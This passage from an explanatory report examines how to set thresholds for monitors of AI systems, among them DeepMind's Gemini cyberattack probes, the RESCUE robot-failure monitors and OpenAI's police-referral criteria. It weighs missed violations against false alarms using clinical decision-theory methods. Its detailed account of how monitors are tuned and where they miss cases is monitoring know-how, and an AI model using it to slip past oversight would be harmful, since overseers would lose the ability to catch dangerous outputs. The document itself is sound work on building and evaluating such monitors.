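Some developers write down weights for the errors, though these can be hard to interpret as costs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 50 for wrong flags on ordinary traffic, and 2 for wrong flags on "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They wanted almost no flags on ordinary prompts but could accept occasional flags on security questions.

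The weights here apply to error rates, as they do in Youden's J, and the false positive rate on ordinary traffic gets ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because attacks are rare, each miss still counts more than each false positive. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary traffic, a miss counts about 100 times as much as a false positive (5/50 × 999). A false positive counts more than a miss only if more than about one prompt in 11 is an attack.

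The data used to set the thresholds contained short attacks and ordinary short prompts but no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 did not affect any threshold. It affects only the later comparison of finished classifiers on the test data.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then changed it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the change cut the miss rate from 16.7% to 8.6% on short attacks and from 39% to 26% on attacks spread over several turns, but raised the rate of wrong flags on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. They report results for both weightings, so readers can see how much depends on the weight. But they made the change in response to the error rates, so the final weights reflect which results they found acceptable rather than an independent estimate of how bad each error is.

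### Net benefit for a range of cost ratios

Often people can agree that a miss is somewhere between 10 and 50 times as bad as a false positive, but not on a single number. Medical researchers handle this with net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after scaling them down:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t).

The threshold t is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. By the break-even rule, t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, so t is 1/(1 + 16), or 6%. The paper recommends asking for the lowest and highest number of false positives that people would accept for each true positive, then checking the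 model over the corresponding range of thresholds. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends choosing the range with clinicians and patients before the analysis.

A decision curve plots net benefit against t. It usually includes two reference lines, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero. The table shows the net benefit of the medical assistant's two fixed thresholds per 100,000 conversations. One unit of net benefit equals one violation caught with no false warnings.

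| Cost ratio | t | Strict, either world | Loose, World A | Loose, World B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 50 | −678 | −250 |
| 5 | 17% | 140 | −142 | 200 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 185 | 126 | 425 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 194 | 179 | 470 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 198 | 203 | 490 |

If everyone agrees that the ratio is between 10 and 50, they don't need a more exact figure, because the strict threshold is better across that whole range in World A and the loose threshold is better across it in World B. At a ratio of 5, the loose threshold in World A is worse than having no monitor. A decision curve removes the need for an exact cost ratio, but it still requires labels because it is calculated from the numbers of true and false positives.

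### The dispute over averaging

If the curves of two models cross inside the plausible range, one option is to average each curve over the range. Statisticians disagree about whether and how to do this.

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) objected to a popular measure, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. They imagined a disease that 20% of patients have, and that is deadly if missed but easy to treat. One test had 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the other had 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first test is clearly preferable, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.41 against 0.14. Net benefit at a threshold of 5%, where a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, ranked the tests correctly, with 0.169 for the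 first and 0.098 for the second.

Flores and colleagues accept these results but attribute the problem to the range of cost ratios that the Brier score covers. The score equals the average cost when C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of the weight therefore falls on cases where a false positive is worse than a miss, which no clinician would believe about this disease. They propose averaging only over a plausible interval.

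They tested this on models of breast cancer risk, where guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but it had the lowest average cost within the guideline range.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, are more cautious. They prove that at any single threshold, net benefit and the cost behind the Brier score always rank models the same way. Across thresholds the rankings can differ, because net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant while the Brier score holds the sum of the two costs constant. Using examples such as statins, osteoporosis drugs and prostate screening, they find that each assumption is valid only in special circumstances. They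 advise working out how both costs vary in the setting where people will use the model.

In World A, this can change the decision. Suppose the cost ratio is equally likely to be 20 or 300. If we fix the cost of a miss at 1, a false positive costs 1/20 or 1/300, so the loose threshold's 1,485 extra false positives cost 39.6 on average. The 15 misses it prevents would have cost only 15, so the strict threshold is better. If we instead fix the cost of a false positive at 1, a miss costs 20 or 300. Preventing 15 misses then saves 2,400 on average, which is more than the 1,485 that the extra false positives cost, so the loose threshold is better.

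Both calculations are correct, but they describe different kinds of uncertainty. An operator who knows what a review costs but is unsure how badly a missed violation harms patients should hold the cost of a false positive fixed. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over an interval of ratios, which is fine once someone has decided which cost to hold fixed, but the interval alone does not determine that choice.

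### When nobody can state the costs

Instead of stating costs, one can cap the false-positive rate and use the lowest threshold that stays under the cap, which catches the most violations the cap allows. This is the Neyman–Pearson rule. For the medical assistant, the strict threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.3% in both worlds, and the loose one has 1.8% in World A and 1.5% in World B. A cap of 1% leads to the strict threshold in both worlds and a cap of 2% leads to the loose one in both, so each cap gives the wrong threshold in one world.

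An operator who caps the false-positive rate assumes that false positives below the cap do no harm and that no number of prevented misses could justify exceeding it. The operator also assumes that the rate measured in testing will hold after launch. When violations are rare, the operator can check the cap with almost no labels, because nearly all cases are harmless and the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the share of cases flagged. For the same reason, the cap does little more than limit the number of flags.

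A review budget limits the number of flags. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and need ten minutes for each flag, they can read 600, so the operator flags the 600 highest scores. When the number of flags is fixed, the cost ratio doesn't affect which of two monitors is better, because each additional violation among the 600 replaces a false positive. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit and precision then rank monitors in the same order.

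Deciding how large the review budget should be still requires weighing the costs of the two errors. Moving from the strict to the loose threshold takes 250 more hours of review, which is 50 minutes for each miss prevented in World B and almost 17 hours in World A. A fixed budget that can't cover those hours rules out the loose threshold in both worlds, despite this difference. A generous budget can lead reviewers to read cases from bands where violations are too rare to justify the time.

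Minimax regret means choosing the threshold whose largest regret is smallest. A threshold's regret is how much more it costs than the best threshold in the same world. This method still needs costs, or a range of them, but not the probabilities of World A and World B. With costs of 1 and 20, the loose threshold has a regret of 1,185 in World A and zero in World B, while the strict one has zero in World A and 4,800 in World B, so the loose threshold is the minimax regret choice.

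The minimax regret choice depends heavily on which worlds are on the list. Suppose the operator allows for anything from 0 to 1,500 violations in the band. The largest regret is then 30,000 for the strict threshold and 1,500 for the loose one, and the loose one has the smaller maximum at any cost ratio above 1. But the same reasoning would lead the operator to flag all 98,000 conversations that score below 0.6. Minimax regret is sensible only if some evidence rules out the extreme cases.

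### What the flag achieves

The cost of a miss is how much worse the outcome is without the flag than with it, not the whole harm that the violation does. Elkan's version of the rule has a cost for each of the four outcomes, so correct decisions can have costs too. C_FP is the cost of flagging a harmless case minus the cost of letting it pass, and C_FN is the cost of letting a violation pass minus the cost of flagging it.

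Elkan warns that these costs must be measured from the same starting point. His example is a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, published with a cost of 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for rejecting a good one, and 0 for rejecting a bad one. The bank's cash position is the same after any rejection, so the last two figures should be equal. They differ because the table counts lost profit as a cost only for good customers.

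His example of card fraud shows that costs can also vary from case to case. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

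For the medical assistant, suppose a review costs 1 unit whether or not the conversation is a violation, and an unstopped violation does 21 units of harm. If a flag prevents all of that harm, flagging a violation saves a net 20 units, and the break-even share is 4.8%, as before. If a flag prevents only half, because reviewers overlook some violations or reach the patient too late, the break-even share doubles to 9.5%. If it prevents less than about 24%, the loose threshold isn't worthwhile even in World B. The Parkinson's chatbot that Lange and colleagues studied is an extreme case, since a flag came too late to help the person in that conversation.

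When a flag triggers a less drastic action, a false positive does less harm, which justifies a lower threshold. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends the cases in between to a larger language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

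### RESCUE: good detection that did not pay

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the difference between detecting failures and acting on them. It studied monitors that raise an alarm when a robot arm seems to be failing at its task. Two AI models that control such arms, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, together made 1,562 simulated attempts, of which 262 failed.

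During each attempt, they saved the complete state of the simulation every few steps. They could then return to a saved state and try different responses from it, which is impossible in most real deployments. In one response, the robot continued. In another, it followed a fixed recovery script in which it paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and moved back before trying again. They ran 128,340 of these continuations. They calculated the cost of a third response, stopping and restarting the task, without simulating it.

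The number of failures that could have been avoided depended on the response. In the main OpenVLA-OFT condition, 66 attempts failed, and only 14 of them contained a saved state from which continuing had an estimated 50% or better chance of success. When the recovery script was also available, the number rose to 34. But in two other conditions, which used a deliberately weakened controller, the script could have recovered fewer failures than continuing.

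Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then derived the highest false-positive rate at which stopping and restarting still costs less than never intervening:

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) / (cost of a false positive).

This formula is the section's break-even rule written in terms of rates, where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures that set off the alarm. T is the length of a failed attempt, t is the time of the alarm, and c is the cost of one time step, so a correct alarm saves c × (T − t). A false positive costs one reset plus the expected cost of a new attempt, minus the cost avoided by cutting the old attempt short.

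One of the monitors counts the steps since the robot's hand last moved noticeably. On the main OpenVLA-OFT condition, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 88% of these, on average at step 133 of 220. A correct alarm thus saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, while a false positive added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. Acting on alarms therefore saves effort overall only if more than 93% of them are correct. The break-even false-positive rate was 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, so only about two thirds of the alarms were correct. Acting on them increased the effort per completed task by the equivalent of 0.08 resets (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14).

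Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-positive rate of no more than 2.0 to 3.3% in the two main conditions for its alarms to be worth acting on. The monitors were tuned for 5%, a typical Neyman–Pearson cap, which was already above this limit. Some exceeded even 5%, and one type, based on the controller's internal activations, reached 26.5% on new tasks. Another type, which measures how much several actions sampled from the controller differ, stayed at 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still had a higher estimated cost than never intervening.

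Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of the usual measures of detection accuracy and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks (which overlap, so they are not independent tests), but none of the 15 combinations was shown to cost less than never intervening. Part of the explanation is that all the failures were attempts that ran out of time. They were therefore always the longest attempts, and a score that only counted steps separated them perfectly from the successes.

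Choosing the threshold to minimise cost, as this section recommends, did not make the monitors useful. For five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the best threshold on the tuning data was so high that the monitor raised no alarms on the new data. This is a sensible outcome, because ignoring a monitor can be the lowest-cost choice.

Such monitors can still be useful. In the weakened conditions, where failures were more common, the monitor based on internal activations lowered the cost in three of six tests, most clearly where 34% of attempts failed. In the main conditions, having the same alarms trigger the recovery script instead of a restart reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor was shown to be better than doing nothing.

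The assumed costs also favour never intervening. In these simulations a failure wastes time but breaks no objects and injures nobody, so a miss has a low cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the cost of time, setting a typical successful attempt at a tenth of the cost of a reset. They varied this ratio from a twentieth to a half for the step-counting monitor, and acting on its alarms still cost more than never intervening. But they did not vary the harm from a failure, which would need a different figure for a robot that handles glass or works near people.

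## Finding out what false warnings and misses cost

The medical assistant's cost ratio of 20 has so far been an assumption. An operator can estimate the ratio by asking the people affected by these errors how many false warnings they would accept to avoid one missed violation. The answers depend on whom the operator asks and how, and usually give a range rather than a single number.

### Listing who bears each error

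The consequences of an error depend on what happens after a flag, so the operator has to decide that first. Suppose a pharmacist spends ten minutes reading each of the medical assistant's flagged conversations and phones the patient if the advice was dangerous.

| | False positive | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient | a stranger reads a private conversation, and perhaps an alarming phone call follows | a wrong dose and possibly an injury |
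| The pharmacist | ten minutes | nothing directly |
| The patient's doctor | perhaps a pointless query | treating the consequences |
| Other patients | a longer wait before someone reads their flagged conversations | nothing directly |
| The operator | wages, and users who leave because they feel watched | legal claims and lost trust |

People easily overlook harm that falls on someone else. Women in a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, cared more about finding possible cancers than about avoiding false positives. But the extra examinations take up staff and money that the health service needs for other patients, which the study raises as an ethical problem. A pharmacist with a long queue might instead give too little weight to missed errors, because it is the patient who takes the wrong dose.

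### Asking for a trade-off

The operator can then ask each group: "How many needless reviews would you accept to catch one more conversation with dangerous dosing advice?" Someone who answers 20 thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false positives, so the cost ratio is 20.

Some people find it easier to think about a single case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a prostate biopsy. The doctor would not do one at a 1% risk of aggressive cancer, but would at 99%. Raising the first figure and lowering the second leads to a risk at which the doctor is no longer sure.

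The doctor in the example would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. The cost ratio is 9, because one biopsy finds the cancer and the other nine are needless. An operator who asks how many reviews someone would do to find one violation has to subtract one from the answer to get the ratio. This hardly matters if the answer is 200, but it turns an answer of 2 into a ratio of 1.

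Whoever asks the question must also specify what a catch achieves. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Australia about 500 of every 10,000 women screened are called back for more tests, and about 60 of those have cancer. That is roughly 7 false positives for each cancer found. The number for each life saved is much higher, because many women with a cancer found by screening would have survived anyway or die despite treatment. An operator who asks about "one violation caught" and later reads the answer as "one injury prevented" gets the cost ratio wrong by a large factor.

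Here is what three hypothetical answers would mean for the 1,500 conversations between the medical assistant's two thresholds:

| Needless reviews accepted per catch | Break-even share | Violations in the band that justify the loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1% | 137 or more |
| 20 | 4.8% | 72 or more |
| 200 | 0.5% | 8 or more |

The operator should keep all three rows. If experts later find that the band contains about 300 violations, everyone who gave one of these answers should prefer the loose threshold, and if it contains five, they should all prefer the strict one. They would disagree only if the number is between 8 and 136.

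It is best to collect the answers before anyone knows how the thresholds perform. Otherwise people may adjust their view of how bad each kind of error is to support a result they like. Google DeepMind's team ran the same risk when it changed the weights for its Gemini probes after seeing the miss rates.

### What patients and clinicians answered

Medical researchers have asked such questions for decades, mostly about cancer screening. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) surveyed 479 American women who had never had breast cancer. For each life saved, 63% would accept 500 or more false positives, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The best estimate of the actual number was between 30 and 200.

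Inexperience with false positives doesn't seem to explain these answers. Of the 76 women who had had one, 39% would accept 10,000 or more. The women also didn't expect too much of screening, since they thought mammograms missed more cancers than they do. But only 38% wanted to consider false positives when deciding whether to be screened, so some women may have given very high numbers because they didn't care about false positives, not because they had thought through a ratio.

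Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, analysed the answers of 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals in Britain to a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with different advantages. The options were a standard scan for bowel cancer and an enhanced scan that found one more cancer per 5,000 people but sent more healthy people for a needless colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false positives between questions to find the highest number at which each participant still preferred the enhanced scan. A parallel set of questions dealt with polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

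| Median false positives accepted | Patients | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| per extra person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

(The polyp figures apply the fall in specificity to all 5,000 people. Applied only to the 3,750 without polyps, it gives about 17 and 4.5.)

The patients' median for cancer was the highest number offered, so it mostly reflects the upper limit of the questions. Of the 72 patients, 27 preferred the enhanced scan at every number, compared with 3 of the 50 professionals.

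Taken literally, the patients' answer has consequences that few of them probably intended. Boone and colleagues told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, the patients' 4,250 needless colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found, and the professionals' 1,250 would cause two or three. The patients' answer would also make the scan pointless, because about one person in 3,160 still has cancer after a clear standard scan. Someone who accepts 4,250 needless colonoscopies per cancer should therefore want everyone to have a colonoscopy, whatever the scan shows.

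The patients may not be wrong, but an operator who gets an answer like theirs should explain its consequences and ask again. When participants accepted the largest number of false positives, Boone and colleagues showed them extra slides as a reminder of the harms, and 16 of 47 then changed their answer about cancer. They also repeated one question to check for consistency and included another in which one option was better in every respect. A later American study, *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, taught participants what true-positive and true-negative rates mean and quizzed them with feedback before asking them to choose.

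The ratios for cancer and polyps differ by a factor of almost 200, perhaps partly because of how the choice was presented. Patients accepted a fall in specificity of 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps, which is not a very large difference. The ratios are much further apart mainly because the same gain in sensitivity finds one more cancer but 125 more people with polyps. Participants saw both percentages and counts, and nobody knows which they relied on. An operator should therefore phrase the question in counts, at the volume reviewers will face.

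*Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (Pillay, Guitard and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 82 studies and found, with low certainty, that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer. Because none of the evidence tested an upper limit, using this minimum as the cost ratio would probably give false positives too much weight.

None of these numbers can be reused for the medical assistant, because a ten-minute review is much less unpleasant than a colonoscopy, and most bad dosing advice does less harm than an undetected cancer. But the studies show that answers within one group can vary by orders of magnitude, and that patients' answers can differ from professionals' by a factor of three or more.

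### When the answers disagree

Boone and colleagues ask whose weights an evaluation should use. Clinicians know more about the consequences, while patients undergo the tests and, as members of society, pay for them. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* holds that patients' views ultimately matter more. That seems right for harms to patients, but patients have no special authority over how many hours a pharmacist works.

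Averaging the answers can produce a view that nobody holds. Pearce and colleagues asked 802 Australians about using AI to read mammograms, again with a choice experiment, and found three groups. About 40% cared mostly about accuracy, 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% had other concerns. If a screening program ignores these differences and uses AI in ways that people dislike, participation could fall by up to 22%, according to their model.

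Arithmetic cannot always settle a disagreement. Suppose pharmacists would accept 10 needless reviews per catch and patients would accept 200, and the band turns out to hold 40 violations and 1,460 harmless conversations. The pharmacists want the strict threshold and the patients want the loose one. One might try to choose the threshold that the other side minds less:

| Unit of cost | Loss to pharmacists from the loose threshold | Loss to patients from the strict threshold |
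| --- | --- | --- |
| one false positive | 1,060 | 6,540 |
| one miss | 106 | 33 |

The patients have far more to lose if we measure losses in false positives, but the pharmacists do if we measure them in misses. Both rows use the same answers, and those answers give no reason to prefer either unit. Someone with the authority to decide has to choose between the two groups, and should say openly that they are making a choice instead of presenting an average as a measurement.

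Some harms are hard to compare. Health economists often put different harms on a common scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Pillay and colleagues estimate that a false positive mammogram lowers a woman's quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04 on such a scale. Suppose preventing a death gives a woman 20 more years in perfect health. If the effect of a false positive lasts a month, one death is as bad as about 6,900 false positives, but if it lasts a year, the number is about 570. Disagreement about how the two harms compare then becomes disagreement about how long the effect lasts, which researchers can at least study.

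Even a common unit can give an impossible trade-off. Pearce and colleagues used waiting time as the unit. On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists if results came 10 days sooner. They would accept AI deciding which mammograms a radiologist sees at all only if results came 21 days sooner, which can't happen because Australian women currently wait only about two weeks.

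### Separate limits for each error

An alternative to a cost ratio is to set a minimum standard for each kind of error. This is how automated external defibrillators, which read the heart's rhythm and determine whether to advise an electric shock, are evaluated. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Heart Association's criteria, which an international standard for defibrillators reproduces. Specificity must be above 99% for a normal heart rhythm, and sensitivity must be above 90% for coarse ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is fatal without a shock. Three other classes of rhythm have their own targets.

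The criteria allow a larger share of misses than of false alarms, even though a miss can be fatal. One likely reason is that the device analyses the rhythm again during the resuscitation and may correct a miss, but a shock can't be undone. The people who use these devices often have no medical training and follow the instructions they hear, so there is often no expert present to catch a false alarm before the patient is shocked.

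When a standard sets a separate limit for each type of error, very good performance on one cannot make up for poor performance on the other. A medical body has already set both limits for all manufacturers, so no manufacturer decides how many missed heart rhythms a better specificity is worth. Such standards are useful where people can agree on which error rates are unacceptable but not on how many false warnings are as bad as one miss.

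Separate limits can also rule out every option. If the medical assistant had to meet the same two limits, neither threshold would pass in either world:

| | Sensitivity (above 90%) | Specificity (above 99%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World A, strict | 88.9% | 99.7% |
| World A, loose | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| World B, strict | 20.0% | 99.7% |
| World B, loose | 50.0% | 98.5% |

In World A, a threshold slightly below 0.9 might meet both limits, since it needs to catch only three more violations. In World B, no threshold can meet both, because even the loose one catches only half of the violations and already has too many false positives. The operator would then need a better monitor. An operator using only a cost ratio would never have to conclude this, because some threshold always has the lowest cost.

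A standard also has to specify which cases count. Lim and colleagues report that one commercial system, cprINSIGHT, gives no decision in about 30% of analyses during chest compressions, and that its published performance covers only the other 70%. A monitor looks better if it can skip difficult cases. When they tested their own method on recordings from 464 people, they counted the undecided cases. The method met the two criteria they could judge, both for specificity, under six kinds of electrical noise, but failed when the interference from chest compressions was stronger. Only 41 of the 464 people had ventricular fibrillation, so a limit on misses can be hard to check even when experts have labelled every case.

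### Why the tenth false alarm can cost more than the first

A fixed cost ratio assumes that every false positive does the same harm. This may be wrong if reviewers pay less attention to each flag as the number of flags grows. For example, the medical assistant's reviewers might recognise 95% of the violations among 500 flags a week, but only 80% of those among 2,000.

| | Violations flagged | Violations recognised |
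| --- | --- | --- |
| World A, strict | 200 | 190 |
| World A, loose | 215 | 172 |
| World B, strict | 200 | 190 |
| World B, loose | 500 | 400 |

In World A, the loose threshold flags more violations, but the reviewers recognise fewer. They overlook 30 more of the 200 violations that score at least 0.9. If each missed violation does 21 units of harm, as in the previous section, this adds 630 units. That is about 0.4 units for each of the 1,485 extra false positives, in addition to the 1 unit counted for each review. In World B, the loose threshold remains better as long as reviewers recognise more than about 52% of the flagged violations.

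Alerts in medical software provide some evidence that this happens. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and 10% less likely with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Some of this may have been good judgment rather than fatigue, because a reminder the clinician has already rejected is often not worth accepting the second time. Ancker and colleagues also found no sign that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time.

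Research on tornado warnings is more divided. About three quarters of warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, other things being equal. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other protective action.

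Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached the opposite conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. But residents' beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, so it is hard to see how the actual ratio could have changed their behaviour by making them consciously distrust warnings.

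The result from Simmons and Sutter deserves some weight because deaths and injuries are better evidence than what people say they did or would do. However, counties with many false alarms may also differ in housing, terrain or the time of day at which tornadoes strike, and no statistical adjustment captures all of that. The cry-wolf effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain and probably differs between professionals who must open every alert and families who can ignore a siren. An operator can measure the effect by slipping known violations into the queue at different alert volumes and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

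### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

OpenAI faces most of these difficulties when it decides whether to report a user to the police. False reports and missed threats harm different people, and nobody has a common scale for comparing those harms. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, but it did not tell the police. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided that it did not meet the company's criterion for reporting, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

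On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, lists the victims as the shooter's mother and stepbrother, five students and a teacher. The shooter had kept using ChatGPT after the ban. OpenAI later discovered a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

OpenAI employees had already been arguing about the threshold in general. Mint, retelling a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, describes a meeting where staff reviewed about ten cases to agree on criteria. OpenAI was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. Its investigators wanted to refer many more, while its legal team wanted to give users more privacy, a view chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly also expressed.

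In one of the cases, a teenager in Texas role-played school shootings with ChatGPT for hours at a time. He uploaded photographs of himself with a gun, a map of his school and pictures of classmates he imagined killing. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. The company did report a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting.

The safety argument for a lower threshold is strong. A school shooting is irreversible, and the company may be the only one outside the user's home that knows about the plan. The old criterion also required evidence that dangerous people often don't provide. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

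The privacy argument covers harms beyond embarrassment or the distress of an unannounced police visit. Leyton-Brown, the computer scientist quoted earlier, told CityNews about parents who got into trouble when automated systems reported photographs of their children in the bath, and about innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a duty to report suspicious conversations would logically extend to emails, text messages and almost everything else people write. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. The team behind the Parkinson's chatbot kept it anonymous for a similar reason.

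To weigh false warnings against misses, OpenAI could start with a question such as "How many needless police visits would you accept to prevent one killing?" Someone who answers 1,000 should want OpenAI to report a user whenever the report has more than about a 0.1% chance of preventing a killing. Someone who answers 100 should want a report only above about 1%. Both figures seem far below what "credible and imminent" ordinarily suggests, so either the company considers a police visit very harmful, or it expects most visits to prevent nothing, or the criterion is too strict. OpenAI has not published a ratio that would show which.

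### Why more referrals are not evidence of a better threshold

If OpenAI continues to make 200 or more referrals a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it will make at least 800 in a year, at least about 27 times the earlier 15 to 30. The comparison is imprecise because the earlier figure comes from unnamed sources, and changes in the number of users or in the automated detection would also affect the count.

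The increase shows that OpenAI reports more people but, as with any flag count, not how many of them were dangerous. If the looser criteria add about 780 referrals a year, someone who would accept 1,000 needless police visits to prevent one killing would consider them justified if they prevented one killing a year, while someone who would accept only 100 visits would need them to prevent eight. The number of referrals doesn't show whether they prevented none, one or twenty.

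OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots and cites two news reports. Rijo describes one of the cases, in which police arrested a Brazilian farmer after he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. In another case, police in Florida arrested a man who had described plans to murder his ex-girlfriend. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) calls it plausible that the report prevented harm. It may well have, but the arrest doesn't show what the man would have done otherwise, and two selected cases are weak evidence about the other 200.

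Even a complete record of later violence would be hard to interpret. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has harmed nobody, which seems to support the decision not to report him. If OpenAI had reported him, the same outcome would have looked like a successful intervention.

OpenAI's statement that its new criteria would catch the Tumbler Ridge account is weak evidence that the criteria are good. OpenAI already knew about that account when it revised them, or at least when it confirmed the result, and any sufficiently loose criterion catches a known case. It is still unclear how many harmless users write similar things.

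The two errors also differ in how visible they are. The miss in Tumbler Ridge led to eight funerals, seven lawsuits, a meeting with Canadian ministers and a public apology from Altman. A needless police visit usually gets no public attention. The family may not know that an AI company was behind it, and has good reason to keep quiet if it does. A company that learns only from the harms it can see will therefore keep lowering its threshold after each disaster, even when the unseen harms have become larger in total. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was wrong to lower its threshold, since one preventable mass shooting may be worse than hundreds of needless visits. But that judgement should depend on how much harm each error does, not on how much publicity it gets.

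Some of the conflict disappears if there are milder responses than a police report. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has, since July 2026, alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. The company can use these responses on weaker evidence and report only the most serious cases to the police.

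Geist wants companies to publish their criteria and their yearly number of disclosures. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders argue about the trade-off, but the yearly number alone would have the same weakness as the 200. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but, Rijo notes, has not committed to publishing any particular measure. Useful information about referrals would include how many users the police judged harmless after a visit and what independent experts conclude from cases just above and just below the criterion.

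OpenAI has released more informative results for another kind of harm. In early tests, its new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Reviewers had about half as many images to check, which is evidence of an improvement however one weighs false warnings against misses. The comparison was possible only because someone had established which images were abusive.

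## Setting a provisional threshold before any labels exist

An operator often has to launch a monitor before any expert has labelled a case. Most methods for choosing a threshold without labels come from anomaly detection, the search for cases that differ from the rest. They use the scores of all cases, or of cases presumed harmless. These methods control the number of flags or, under stronger assumptions, the false-positive rate. None of them controls misses, because scores alone don't show which cases are violations.

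### A fixed share of the highest scores

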